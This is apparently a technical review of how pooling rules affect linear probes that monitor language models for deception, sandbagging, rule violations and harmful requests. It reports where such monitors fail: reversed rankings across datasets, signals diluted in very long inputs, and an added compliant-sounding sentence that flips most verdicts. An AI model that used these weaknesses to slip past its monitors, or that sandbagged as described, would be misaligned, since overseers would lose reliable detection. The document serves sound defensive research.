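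For deception, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and the researchers chose the earliest layer with the highest score. Such small differences on the training data give almost no evidence about which layer transfers best to Roleplaying, and the best pooling rule for Roleplaying could be different at another layer.

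## Deception probes moved from role-play to sandbagging

Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs follow a design by Apollo Research, which had reported much better results on a larger model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Later tests on other models and datasets have been far less successful, and one of them compared two pooling rules.

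One version of Apollo's probe learns from pairs like these, with honest and dishonest instructions. It trains on each token of a statement separately, leaving out the last five. To score a new response, the probe scores every token and averages the scores. Apollo therefore used mean pooling only for scoring. Training on separate tokens can give a different direction from training on averaged responses. Apollo warned that such probes were not yet robust enough to be the only defence.

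One of Apollo's test sets covers sandbagging, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) defines as a model concealing its true capabilities. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities would look safer than it is. In Apollo's dataset, the model is prompted to underperform on some multiple-choice questions and to answer others normally.

### From one deception dataset to another

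In August 2026, a researcher used three of Apollo's datasets to test how well probes transfer in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The first has 287 role-play responses in which a character has a reason to lie, the second has 171 responses from a trader who may hide the use of inside information, and the third has 932 sandbagging responses. For each model, the researcher averaged the activations over the whole response, trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, for a total of 30 cross-dataset tests. The activations came from a layer 27.5% of the way through each model, to match Apollo's choice of layer 22 of 80.

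The deception probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out responses from the training dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 cross-dataset tests, which is about chance. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging did worst.

| Model | AUROC, role-play to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

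In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored a deceptive response above an honest one in only about 16% of pairs. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance cannot explain these reversals. Flipping the sign of every score would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to do so would require labelled examples from the new dataset. The five reversed tests explain only part of the poor transfer, because the other 25 have an average AUROC of about 0.52.

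When the researcher trained and tested probes on sandbagging responses, every model scored 0.99 to 1.00, including the one with 1 billion parameters. Such a high score from a model that small suggests that something simpler than deception separates the two classes in that dataset.

These results do not refute Apollo's. The small models only processed responses that the 70B model had written, so their activations need not reflect any intention to deceive. The researcher also trained on different data and averaged over reasoning that Apollo had left out when scoring. The 8B model's probe reached an AUROC of 0.9365 on held-out role-play responses, just below the minimum of 0.94 that the researcher had set before the transfer tests.

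Still, larger models have the problem too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but as low as 0.147 across datasets.

The role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues included Apollo's probes, retrained on Llama-3.3-70B, the model Apollo had used. When true and false answers came after different prompts, a probe trained on role-play scenarios had an AUROC of 0.941, and one trained on honest and dishonest instructions had 0.862. When both kinds of answer came after the same role-play prompt, the AUROCs fell to 0.819 and 0.438. Both probes did worse than chance (0.393 and 0.170) in a test where the false answer complied with a formatting instruction and the true answer did not.

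### Averaging the whole response or the last four tokens

The researcher who ran the five-model test suspected that averaging over the whole response had made the probes sensitive to format. The role-play responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses contain reasoning, a multiple-choice answer and formatting tags.

A format that shifts every score equally cannot reverse the ranking, so the honest and deceptive responses must also differ in some way that causes the probe to rank them in the wrong order.

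An invented example shows how averaging could let this happen. Suppose a probe scores every reasoning token −1, and scores each answer token 1 if the response is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. A deceptive response with 40 reasoning tokens and 10 answer tokens averages −0.6. An honest response with 10 of each averages −0.5, so it wrongly ranks as more deceptive because it has fewer reasoning tokens lowering its average. Averaging over the answer tokens alone would rank the two correctly.

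The researcher rewrote every sandbagging response as one sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the option the model had originally selected, and measured how this changed the AUROC under two pooling rules. One rule averages over the whole response, and the other averages over its last four tokens. Each rule had its own probe, trained on role-play responses pooled in the same way, so the experiment compares two complete procedures rather than one direction applied to two sets of tokens.

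The researcher explored several variations on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and chose four tokens based on the Llama results. They then fixed the whole protocol, including the main comparison, before running it on Llama-3.2-3B. This matters because trying enough templates and token windows will eventually produce a large difference by chance. The 3B model had played no part in these choices, although it had been in the earlier five-model test. Training used 287 role-play responses, and testing used 912 sandbagging responses.

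| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Rewritten responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Rewriting the responses raised the AUROC under one rule and lowered it under the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. To get the interval, the researcher resampled the 912 test responses 10,000 times and recalculated all four AUROCs on each sample, without retraining the probes. The interval therefore does not include the uncertainty from the choice of role-play training responses.

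The researcher later found an error in the code. Some role-play prompts already contain the start of the assistant's reply, but the code had put the rest of the reply in a new message instead of continuing the existing one. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.218 to 0.419 with the whole response and lowered it from 0.570 to 0.376 with the last four tokens. The last-four-token score went from 0.352 above the whole-response score to 0.043 below it, a change of 0.395.

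The whole-response figures fit the invented example, since the ranking was reversed on the original responses and much less so once the reasoning was removed. The last-four figures fit it less well, because rewriting made the ranking much worse, whereas in the example it would leave the ranking by answer tokens unchanged. One possible reason is that the last tokens of an original response can contain information from the reasoning before them, and the rewritten sentence has no reasoning before it.

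The experiment cannot confirm this, because the template removed the reasoning and also changed the length, the wording and the position of the answer. The formatting tags alone are an unlikely cause, since removing only the tags in the exploratory tests brought no meaningful improvement when the researcher averaged over the whole response.

Removing the reasoning also changes what the AUROC measures, because the original labels depended partly on that reasoning. A bare sentence with an answer in it may no longer be deceptive in any clear sense. On the rewritten responses, the AUROC measures only how well a probe recovers the labels of the original responses.

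A probe might predict that label from the topic of the question. The sandbagging questions come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Only 21 of the deceptive responses answer MMLU questions and 29 of the honest ones answer WMDP questions, so the source of the question alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Activations anywhere in the response can reflect the question, so a probe could use this shortcut under either pooling rule. The opposite changes also appeared within MMLU and within WMDP, so topic is probably not the whole explanation, but groups of 21 and 29 are too small to rule that out.

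The result may not extend beyond Llama models. In the exploratory test on Gemma-2-9B, rewriting had almost no effect on the whole-response AUROC. Neither rule produced a usable detector. Both AUROCs on the rewritten responses were below 0.5, and the highest of the four AUROCs, 0.577, was only slightly better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that changing the format can have opposite effects under two pooling rules, but it gives little reason to prefer pooling the last four tokens for detecting deception.

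### Better transfer with the same pooling rule

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained probes on Apollo's role-play data, tested them on its sandbagging data and averaged over the whole response. Their basic probe had an AUROC of 0.606 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the five-model test. They read layer 15 of 32, while the five-model test used a layer near the ninth, and they also labelled the data and scaled the activations differently. Any of these differences could explain the gap, which is larger than the one between the two pooling rules on the original responses in the 3B model. If a probe ranks new data in reverse, it is therefore worth checking the layer and the scaling before attributing the problem to the pooling rule.

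There is also evidence that a probe can miss a better direction that exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for Llama-3.3-70B trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected sycophantic lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the types of statement and lie together did well on every type. In both cases the researchers averaged over tokens, because this transferred better between types of statement than using the last token or training on every token separately.

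Yoo and Skapars looked for such a direction by training logistic regression on small subsets of the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least variation in the activations. Each response then has a handful of coordinates instead of 4,096, so the probe has fewer chances to learn quirks of the role-play data.

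They first used labelled examples from the new dataset to test how well this could work. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on those examples, and stopped when no addition helped. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. The resulting probes did nearly as well on held-out responses as probes trained on the new dataset. Because the search uses labels from the new dataset, its results are an upper limit for the method and not a fair test of transfer.

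The useful components were hard to identify from the role-play data alone. Choosing the same number of components that varied most worked much less well on sandbagging and on one of the insider-trading datasets. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did about as well as using all the activations. The features the probe relied on most were apparently the ones that transferred poorly.

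Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that needs no labels from the new dataset. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. One highly rated component, for example, separated denying or deflecting a question from giving details. The highest rating was 6, so the researchers kept the 19 components that received it in both of two runs.

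| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

In the insider-trading dataset, where a trader decides whether to admit using inside information, the language model's choice closed 78% of the gap between the basic probe and the upper limit. On sandbagging it closed only 25% of the gap, and the resulting AUROC of 0.662 is still too low for a useful monitor. In a third dataset, where the trader has to confirm an earlier lie, the basic probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

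All of these probes use mean pooling, so the improvements come from the choice of components alone. The method would also work with other pooling rules, because a researcher can select the components of each token's activation before pooling. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the same components would help a probe that uses only the last few tokens, and their results cover one model and one training dataset.

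### Directions built from personas

The training text can matter more than the method. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), the choice of instructions for the honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. The paper recommends separate probes for specific kinds of deception.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead looked for directions that many kinds of deception share. They had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker, and the default assistant. Each persona had two versions of its instructions and answered the same ten questions, mostly about whether to disclose unwelcome information. They averaged the layer-14 activations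 over each answer's tokens, then over each persona's answers, to get one vector per persona. They did the same for sycophancy, with five sycophantic personas, five non-sycophantic ones and the default assistant.

The first principal component of these vectors cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones. Mahadik and Skapars used the vectors for detection in two ways. In the simpler one, they scored each response by its dot product with either the first component or the difference of means between harmful and harmless personas, which requires no labelled responses. In the other, they trained a logistic regression probe on each response's position along the first three components.

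The tests of both methods covered five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. The directions transferred to data they were not built from, and the first component and the difference of means worked most consistently. For most pairs of datasets, the three-number probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, with the largest gains where the full-activation probes had transferred poorly. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the three-number probes sometimes did worse, as one would expect if the full activations also contain features that are useful only within that dataset.

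The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, which is where the persona directions helped most. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic personas into one set of directions also improved many transfers between the two behaviours.

The gains for individual pairs of sycophancy datasets are uncertain because the test sets contain only 22 to 40 responses. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appears across many pairs and again in an 8B model. None of the ten datasets involves sandbagging, so it is unknown whether persona directions would prevent the reversal in the five-model test.

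Mahadik and Skapars used mean pooling both to build the directions and to score the datasets. They mention preliminary experiments in which last-token and attention pooling seemed to improve transfer between datasets, but they have not yet compared the pooling rules systematically.

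## Experiments that favour the last token

Three papers from 2026 found that the last token beat averaging in most of their tests. They cover compliance with written rules, truthfulness and sentiment, and errors that two models share, so none of them measures a behavioural trait of the model. Nearly all of their pooling comparisons use the same datasets for training and testing, so they are weak evidence about transfer. In earlier experiments, the last token did best on sycophantic replies that end with the answer, but poorly on high-stakes conversations.

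### Averaging over the rule

Sadhu and colleagues built their compliance detector on the final token, then compared this choice with other pooling rules. Each text in their main dataset, OmniCompliance, pairs a rule with a scenario. For example, a rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the scenario might describe a company that kept it for 400. They removed the outcome of each case, such as a fine, from the original texts. The cases cover 20 domains, including health privacy, financial crime and online platform policies. For each domain, the researchers computed a difference of means in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and tested it on held-out cases from the same domain.

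| Tokens read | Average AUROC | Difference from last token |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 | |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 | −0.020 |
| Max pooling | 0.885 | −0.067 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 | −0.099 |

Averaging over the whole text instead of using the last token lowered the AUROC by 0.099, and the loss was statistically significant in 15 of the 20 domains. Averaging over just the response lowered it by 0.020, so about four fifths of the loss came from including tokens outside the response rather than from averaging itself.

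The paper does not define "response tokens". When Sadhu and colleagues asked other detectors to judge the same cases as responses, they put the scenario in the assistant's turn and supplied the rule as the policy, so the response is probably the scenario. In that case, most of the damage came from averaging over the rule, and two other tests show why. Deleting the rule left the last-token AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.955, while the rule without the scenario gave only 0.563. The rule's tokens carry almost no information about the label, so including them in the average dilutes the scenario and adds noise. (These tests also suggest that the detector measures how much a scenario resembles a violation, whatever the rule happens to be.)

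The losses are more serious than they look, because the baseline is well above 0.5. The researchers picked the best layer for each domain on validation data, and random directions selected the same way averaged 0.714. In nine domains, the average over the whole text was no better than these random directions. A model that only counted words scored 0.896 on the same cases, higher than both max pooling and the average over the whole text.

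The 20 domains are also not fully independent. A direction from one domain had an average AUROC of 0.943 in the other domains, compared with 0.952 in its own. The comparison may therefore amount to 20 measurements of one kind of signal in one text format.

The last token's advantage also depends on how the text ends. When Sadhu and colleagues reordered the texts to end with the rule, the last-token AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of a text changed the detector's verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught, compared with only 3.4% for the word-counting model. A misleading sentence at the start had almost no effect.

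The researchers did not repeat these tests with mean pooling, but an average should be harder to shift this way. An added sentence cannot change the activations before it, so it affects the average only through its own tokens. Thirteen tokens added to a 200-token case make up 6% of the average. The last-token score was also less sensitive in longer texts. A compliant ending moved it by only 0.10 in responses of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.2 in the short cases.

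Limits on text length can cause a similar problem. On a benchmark whose conversations usually exceeded the detector's 512-token limit, the last-token AUROC was 0.46, about chance. No text in the pooling comparison exceeded this limit, so it does not explain the differences in the table.

### Compliance detection on held-out datasets

Only the last-token detector was tested by leaving out one dataset at a time, so its tie with a word-counting model doesn't show whether averaging would have transferred better or worse. The detector did transfer to some extent, averaging 0.728 in this test against 0.557 for random directions.

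The tie hides large differences between datasets.

| Held-out dataset | Last-token detector | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| Questions about finance | 0.737 | 0.836 |
| Questions about law | 0.549 | 0.865 |
| Questions about medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 |
| Average over all 11 datasets | 0.728 | 0.728 |

On OmniCompliance, the activations clearly carried information that the vocabulary of the other datasets did not. The reverse was true on the legal questions, where the last-token detector did no better than random directions. Larger models raised the detector's average slightly, to 0.761 with 3 billion parameters and 0.758 with 8 billion.

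The eleven datasets belong to two families, four about compliance and seven about harmful content. In the main test, the training data always included other datasets from the held-out dataset's family. When Sadhu and colleagues left out a whole family, transfer failed. A direction from the compliance datasets averaged 0.552 on harmful content, and a direction from the harmful-content datasets averaged 0.476 on compliance. The harmful-content direction scored 0.294 on the finance questions, so it usually ranked violations and compliant cases the wrong way round.

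A lead of 0.020 within a dataset is a poor predictor of results in tests like these. In Stacey and colleagues' study, the last token matched the mean on familiar data but did much worse than the mean on a different task.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with three alternatives for two concepts in three models, making 18 comparisons. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions, and pooled only the answer. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of each of 2,000 Yelp reviews and pooled the whole excerpt.

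They estimated directions from half of the questions and reviews, used another quarter to choose how strongly to correct each direction for variation within a class, and compared the pooling rules on the final quarter. The next table gives the results for mean and max pooling, with 95% intervals for the differences.

| Concept | Model | Last token, AUROC | Max minus last token | Mean minus last token |
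|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 (−0.066 to −0.036) | −0.016 (−0.026 to −0.007) |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 (−0.114 to −0.073) | −0.007 (−0.015 to +0.001) |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 (−0.126 to −0.078) | −0.013 (−0.023 to −0.005) |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 (−0.063 to −0.025) | +0.006 (−0.001 to +0.015) |
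| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 (−0.106 to −0.050) | +0.015 (+0.003 to +0.029) |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 (−0.076 to −0.034) | +0.009 (+0.001 to +0.019) |

The other six comparisons used a direction estimated from averaged activations but scored each text by its highest-scoring token. This method never beat the last token, and the paper gives no figures for it.

With 18 comparisons, some differences are likely to appear by chance, so Sadeghi and Becker corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the last token was significantly better in eight of the 12 comparisons in the table, six against max pooling and two against mean pooling (for truthfulness in Llama and Gemma). Mean pooling scored slightly higher for sentiment in all three models, but none of those differences remained significant.

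The case against averaging is weak, because it trailed the last token by at most 0.016 and may have a small advantage for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker suggest this is because sentiment is spread over the whole review. Still, the last token reached at least 0.968 for sentiment, even though the 120-word limit must have cut longer reviews off at an arbitrary point. In these models, the last token can evidently carry a signal from a long stretch of text, even when that text has no natural ending.

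### Why the test of max pooling is unfair

Max pooling performs much worse, but it was tested with a direction fitted at the last token. That direction may separate true from false answers poorly, or in reverse, at tokens in the middle of an answer.

Max pooling can also fail even if the direction works moderately well everywhere. Suppose the last token scores 2 on average in true answers and 0 in false ones, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a last-token AUROC of about 0.92. Suppose also that proper names score about 6 in both kinds of answer. In any answer that contains a name, the highest score will nearly always come from the name, so the maximum barely distinguishes true answers from false ones. This problem would not be visible in the last-token training data if few answers ended in a name.

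A direction fitted on all tokens could avoid this. Names would appear in both classes and add variation within each class along that direction, so the covariance correction would give it less weight. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a direction fitted on all tokens, and they acknowledge that their result does not show one would do worse. The variant that combined averaged activations with the maximum has a similar mismatch, since an average over many tokens lacks much of the variation in single tokens. None of the 18 comparisons therefore tests max pooling with a direction suited to it. The mean-pooled variant had its own direction, which makes it the fairer comparison.

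The method of computing the direction affected AUROC more than the choice between the last token and the mean. Last-token AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98 with the best covariance correction, but 0.60 to 0.89 with the plain difference of means. The small gaps between last-token and mean pooling come from corrected directions, so they may not hold for the plain difference of means, which most recipes for trait vectors use.

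The choice of layer might slightly favour the last token. Sadeghi and Becker fixed the layer in advance at about 44% of each model's depth, then checked that choice by testing ten depths, but only with the last token. Mean pooling might have done better at another depth.

They also split the data by question or review, so no test question appeared in training, but the test answers came from TruthfulQA. They did not try the directions on other truthfulness data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, averaging transferred better between kinds of statement than the last token did. The two findings are compatible if the last token contains a signal that is slightly stronger but more specific to the dataset.

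### Contrast pairs and the length of a text

For one common design, mean pooling adds no information to the last token but can still make a probe worse. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. This matters when one model checks another. They used 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and five datasets of true and false claims.

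For each claim, they wrote two prompts, one ending in "Is this claim true? Yes" and the other in "Is this claim true? No". The probe reads the difference between the model's activations for the two prompts. Suppose each prompt has L tokens. Write S for the sum of the first L − 1 activations, which are the same in both prompts because later tokens cannot affect them, and write y and z for the final activations after "Yes" and "No". Then S cancels:

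mean for "Yes" − mean for "No" = (S + y) / L − (S + z) / L = (y − z) / L

The mean-pooled difference is the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens in the prompt. Gorbett and colleagues confirmed this on 5,030 short factual claims from the Geometry of Truth collection. The two differences had a cosine similarity of 0.99999, and the ratio of their norms matched the number of tokens to within 0.002 on average.

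Dividing by L is harmless if every prompt has the same length, since it changes all scores by the same factor. The typical prompt has about 18 tokens in Geometry of Truth but about 195 in IMDB, a set of film reviews paired with claims about their sentiment. Averaging therefore shrinks the differences about 11 times more in IMDB. The following invented scores show how this affects a threshold.

| | Last token, either dataset | Mean, 18 tokens | Mean, 195 tokens |
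|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 12 | 0.67 | 0.062 |
| False claim | 4 | 0.22 | 0.021 |
| Threshold halfway between | 8 | 0.44 | 0.041 |

With the last token, a threshold of 8 works for both datasets. With mean pooling, a threshold of 0.44 from the short claims rejects every film review claim, and a threshold of 0.041 from the film reviews accepts every short claim. This problem would disappear if true claims scored above 0 and false ones below it, because dividing by L does not change the sign. But that may not hold, because the words "Yes" and "No" produce a large constant difference of their own. In Geometry of Truth, this difference was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between claims.

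Resetting the threshold for each new dataset, as Gorbett and colleagues did in their transfer tests, would correct a change in scale that affects the whole dataset equally, but not the effect of prompt lengths that vary within it. For example, averaging reduces a true claim's last-token score of 12 to 0.20 in a 60-token prompt, and a false claim's score of 4 to 0.40 in a 10-token prompt. The false claim then ranks above the true one, so no threshold can classify both correctly.

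Training on several datasets together can also give some examples too much influence. In a difference of means, each example contributes in proportion to the size of its vector, so after averaging over tokens, a short claim has about 11 times as much influence as an otherwise similar film review.

### Measured effects of the scaling

Gorbett and colleagues ran their experiments with both mean and last-token pooling. Switching from the mean to the last token raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by 0.022 and left that of logistic probes unchanged. False agreement, the share of false claims that both models' probes classify as true, fell from 11.0% to 9.1% with difference-of-means probes and from 12.2% to 8.8% with logistic probes.

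The logistic result fits a problem with thresholds, because false agreement fell although the ranking was no better overall. A threshold can affect false agreement strongly because of how errors combine. If two probes wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × sqrt(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, false agreement is 8.8%. If a poorly placed threshold raises both error rates to 23%, false agreement rises to 10.6%. Geometry of Truth provides direct evidence of such a shift, as its difference-of-means probes accepted 66% of claims with mean pooling and 55% with the last token.

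Gorbett and colleagues argue that the improvement grows with the length of the claims. With the difference of means, false agreement fell by nine percentage points in RTE, a set of text pairs in which one may imply the other, and by less than one in Geometry of Truth, which has the shortest claims. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the improvement was largest in RTE even though its claims have a median of 58 tokens, compared with 121 in BoolQ, a set of passages with yes-or-no questions, and 187 in IMDB. RTE is also by far the smallest dataset, with 277 claims, so its figure is the least certain.

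These rates come from test claims in the same dataset as the training claims. Mean pooling did better in the paper's one comparison across datasets. The researchers trained a second classifier on four datasets to find false claims among those that both probes had accepted. Its AUROC on Geometry of Truth, a dataset it had not seen, was 0.840 with mean pooling and 0.729 with the last token.

That result does not contradict the derivation, because this classifier also took as input the average of the "Yes" and "No" activations, where the shared tokens do not cancel. Mean pooling may therefore have given it useful information about the whole claim. The two figures also refer to different sets of errors. The mean-pooled probes made more mistakes, and Gorbett and colleagues found in another test that weaker probes' shared errors were no harder to detect, and possibly easier.

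### When the shared text does not cancel

A researcher who has only the averaged activations can recover the last-token difference exactly by multiplying each difference by its prompt length. Scaling every difference vector to the same norm also removes the effect of prompt length, but it discards any information in the vector's size.

Neither correction works for pairs of unequal length. In the Bishkek example, the ten shared tokens make up 10/12 of one average and 10/14 of the other, so subtracting the averages leaves about 12% of the shared tokens' average activation. Over many pairs, this remainder mostly cancels if neither class tends to be longer, but it stays in the trait vector if candid replies are usually longer. Last-token pooling avoids this remainder because it never reads the shared tokens directly.

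## Short training texts and very long inputs

Probes are often trained on texts much shorter than the ones they later have to score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes an extreme case in which Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts and tested them on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The probes detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, which are a property of the user's input rather than a trait of the model. The study is still the best evidence on whether a pooling rule works when texts become far longer.

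The training set had about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them single short messages. To make long harmless inputs, the researchers took coding requests from user traffic and added whole code repositories before or after them until the input nearly filled Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. For long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Each long attack is therefore a small harmful passage in a huge amount of harmless code, which is about the worst case for averaging and favours rules based on a local peak.

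### Three rules for finding a short passage

The study compares mean pooling and ordinary attention pooling with three rules designed for longer texts. Below, sₜ is a linear probe's score for token t, and yₜ is the token's activation after a small neural network transforms it.

| Pooling rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Exponential moving average | the largest Eₜ, where Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
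| MultiMax | Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ) |
| Rolling attention (one head) | the largest Rₜ, where Rₜ = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t |

The exponential moving average comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, where Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used it to stop long harmless passages from drowning out a short dangerous one. They train the probe with mean pooling and use the moving average only for scoring. With α = 0.5, each token counts half as much as the one after it, so the last four tokens have 94% of the weight. On requests about biological weapons, the probe with mean-pooled scoring did worse than the smallest of the separate language models they tested as classifiers. With the moving average, it did better than the two smallest.

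Rolling attention combines attention pooling with the sliding window that McKenzie and colleagues had tested. Within each window, a token shares the attention weight with only nine others, however long the text is.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a harmful request contains three consecutive tokens that score 4 each, and a harmless text contains one stray token that scores 5. Every other token scores 0. Both attention rules give each high-scoring token nine times the weight of a token that scores 0.

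| Pooling rule | Harmful, 1,000 tokens | Harmful, 1,000,000 tokens | Harmless, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.012 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Attention over the whole text | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.045 |
| Exponential moving average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| MultiMax, one head | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rolling attention | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Under the mean and ordinary attention, the harmful text scores higher than the harmless one at 1,000 tokens, but its score falls almost to zero at a million. Length does not affect the scores from MultiMax, the moving average or rolling attention. MultiMax ranks the stray token above the harmful request, but the moving average and rolling attention rank a run of high scores above an isolated one.

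### Missed attacks and false alarms

The researchers set each probe's threshold on short prompts and left it unchanged for the long inputs.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs | False alarms on short inputs | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.63% |
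| MultiMax in training and scoring | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 5.35% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in scoring | 0.0% | 44.0% | 1.9% | 21.93% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.64% |

Mean pooling and ordinary attention missed most long attacks because the other tokens diluted the signal. The toy calculation for a signal on a single token showed this effect at only 120 tokens. In a 900,000-token input, a 50-token request makes up less than 0.006% of the average.

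Attention pooling could in principle avoid this by giving the request nearly all the weight, but short training texts don't teach it to do so. For a 50-token request to get half the weight in a 500-token text, its query scores q·y must exceed those of the other tokens by about 2.2. In a 900,000-token text, they must exceed them by about 9.8. A probe that separates the short training texts well has little reason to learn such a large margin. (The paper describes ordinary attention as raising too many alarms on long inputs, but in its results the problem is missed attacks.)

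Something similar happens inside language models that classify text directly. *LongGuard* (2026) studied six safety classifiers and measured how much attention the token that produces the verdict paid to the unsafe passage. When harmless filler lengthened the text from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the researchers lengthened the text by repeating the unsafe passage instead, the attention rose, so the fall was caused by the larger share of harmless text rather than by length itself.

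The 44% false-alarm rate has a different cause. In training, a harmless token can have a high value without affecting the score much if its attention weight is low. MultiMax then drops the weights and takes the highest value, so any of those tokens can raise the score. Training with the maximum from the start reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.8%, but a version with 20 heads instead of 10 still had a rate of 82%.

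These false alarms do not fit the earlier max-pooling calculation, which assumed independent tokens. Under that assumption, a 1.9% rate on short inputs would have grown to about 82% on inputs 90 times as long, and the actual increase in length was probably greater. High values seem to cluster in certain texts, such as particular kinds of code. The long inputs contain entire repositories that the short ones lack, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of length and content.

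The moving average also raised many false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the mean. One reason may be that the Gemini formula differs slightly from the one Cunningham and colleagues use. It smooths raw scores, which have no upper limit, so one extreme token can be enough for an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues convert each token's score to a probability before smoothing, so a single token can add at most 0.5.

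### What the weighted error rewards

The weighted test error combines false-alarm and miss rates on nine test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic count most, because real attacks are rare and a deployed system should almost never flag ordinary users. The paper gives a weight of 50 to each false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to each miss rate, and 2 to each false-alarm rate on harmless questions about security. However, the published test errors match a weight of 2 for misses. For rolling attention, the sums of the three kinds of error rate are 1.93, 82.73 and 18.19 percentage points, which gives

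(50 × 1.93 + 2 × 82.73 + 2 × 18.19) / 114 ≈ 2.62

This matches the published 2.64% apart from rounding. With these weights, missing every long attack adds only 1.75 percentage points to the error, so ordinary attention can miss 88% of them and still have an error of 3.53%. With the stated weight of 5, ordinary attention's error would be about 7.3%, compared with 4.2% for rolling attention. Rolling attention therefore has a larger advantage than the published figures show.

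The weights also affect the thresholds. In an alternative analysis, the researchers gave misses a weight of 1, which favours stricter thresholds.

| Probe, with the lower weight for misses | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 92.2% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in scoring | 2.2% | 3.8% | 24.1% |
| Rolling attention | 10.0% | 0.4% | 16.7% |

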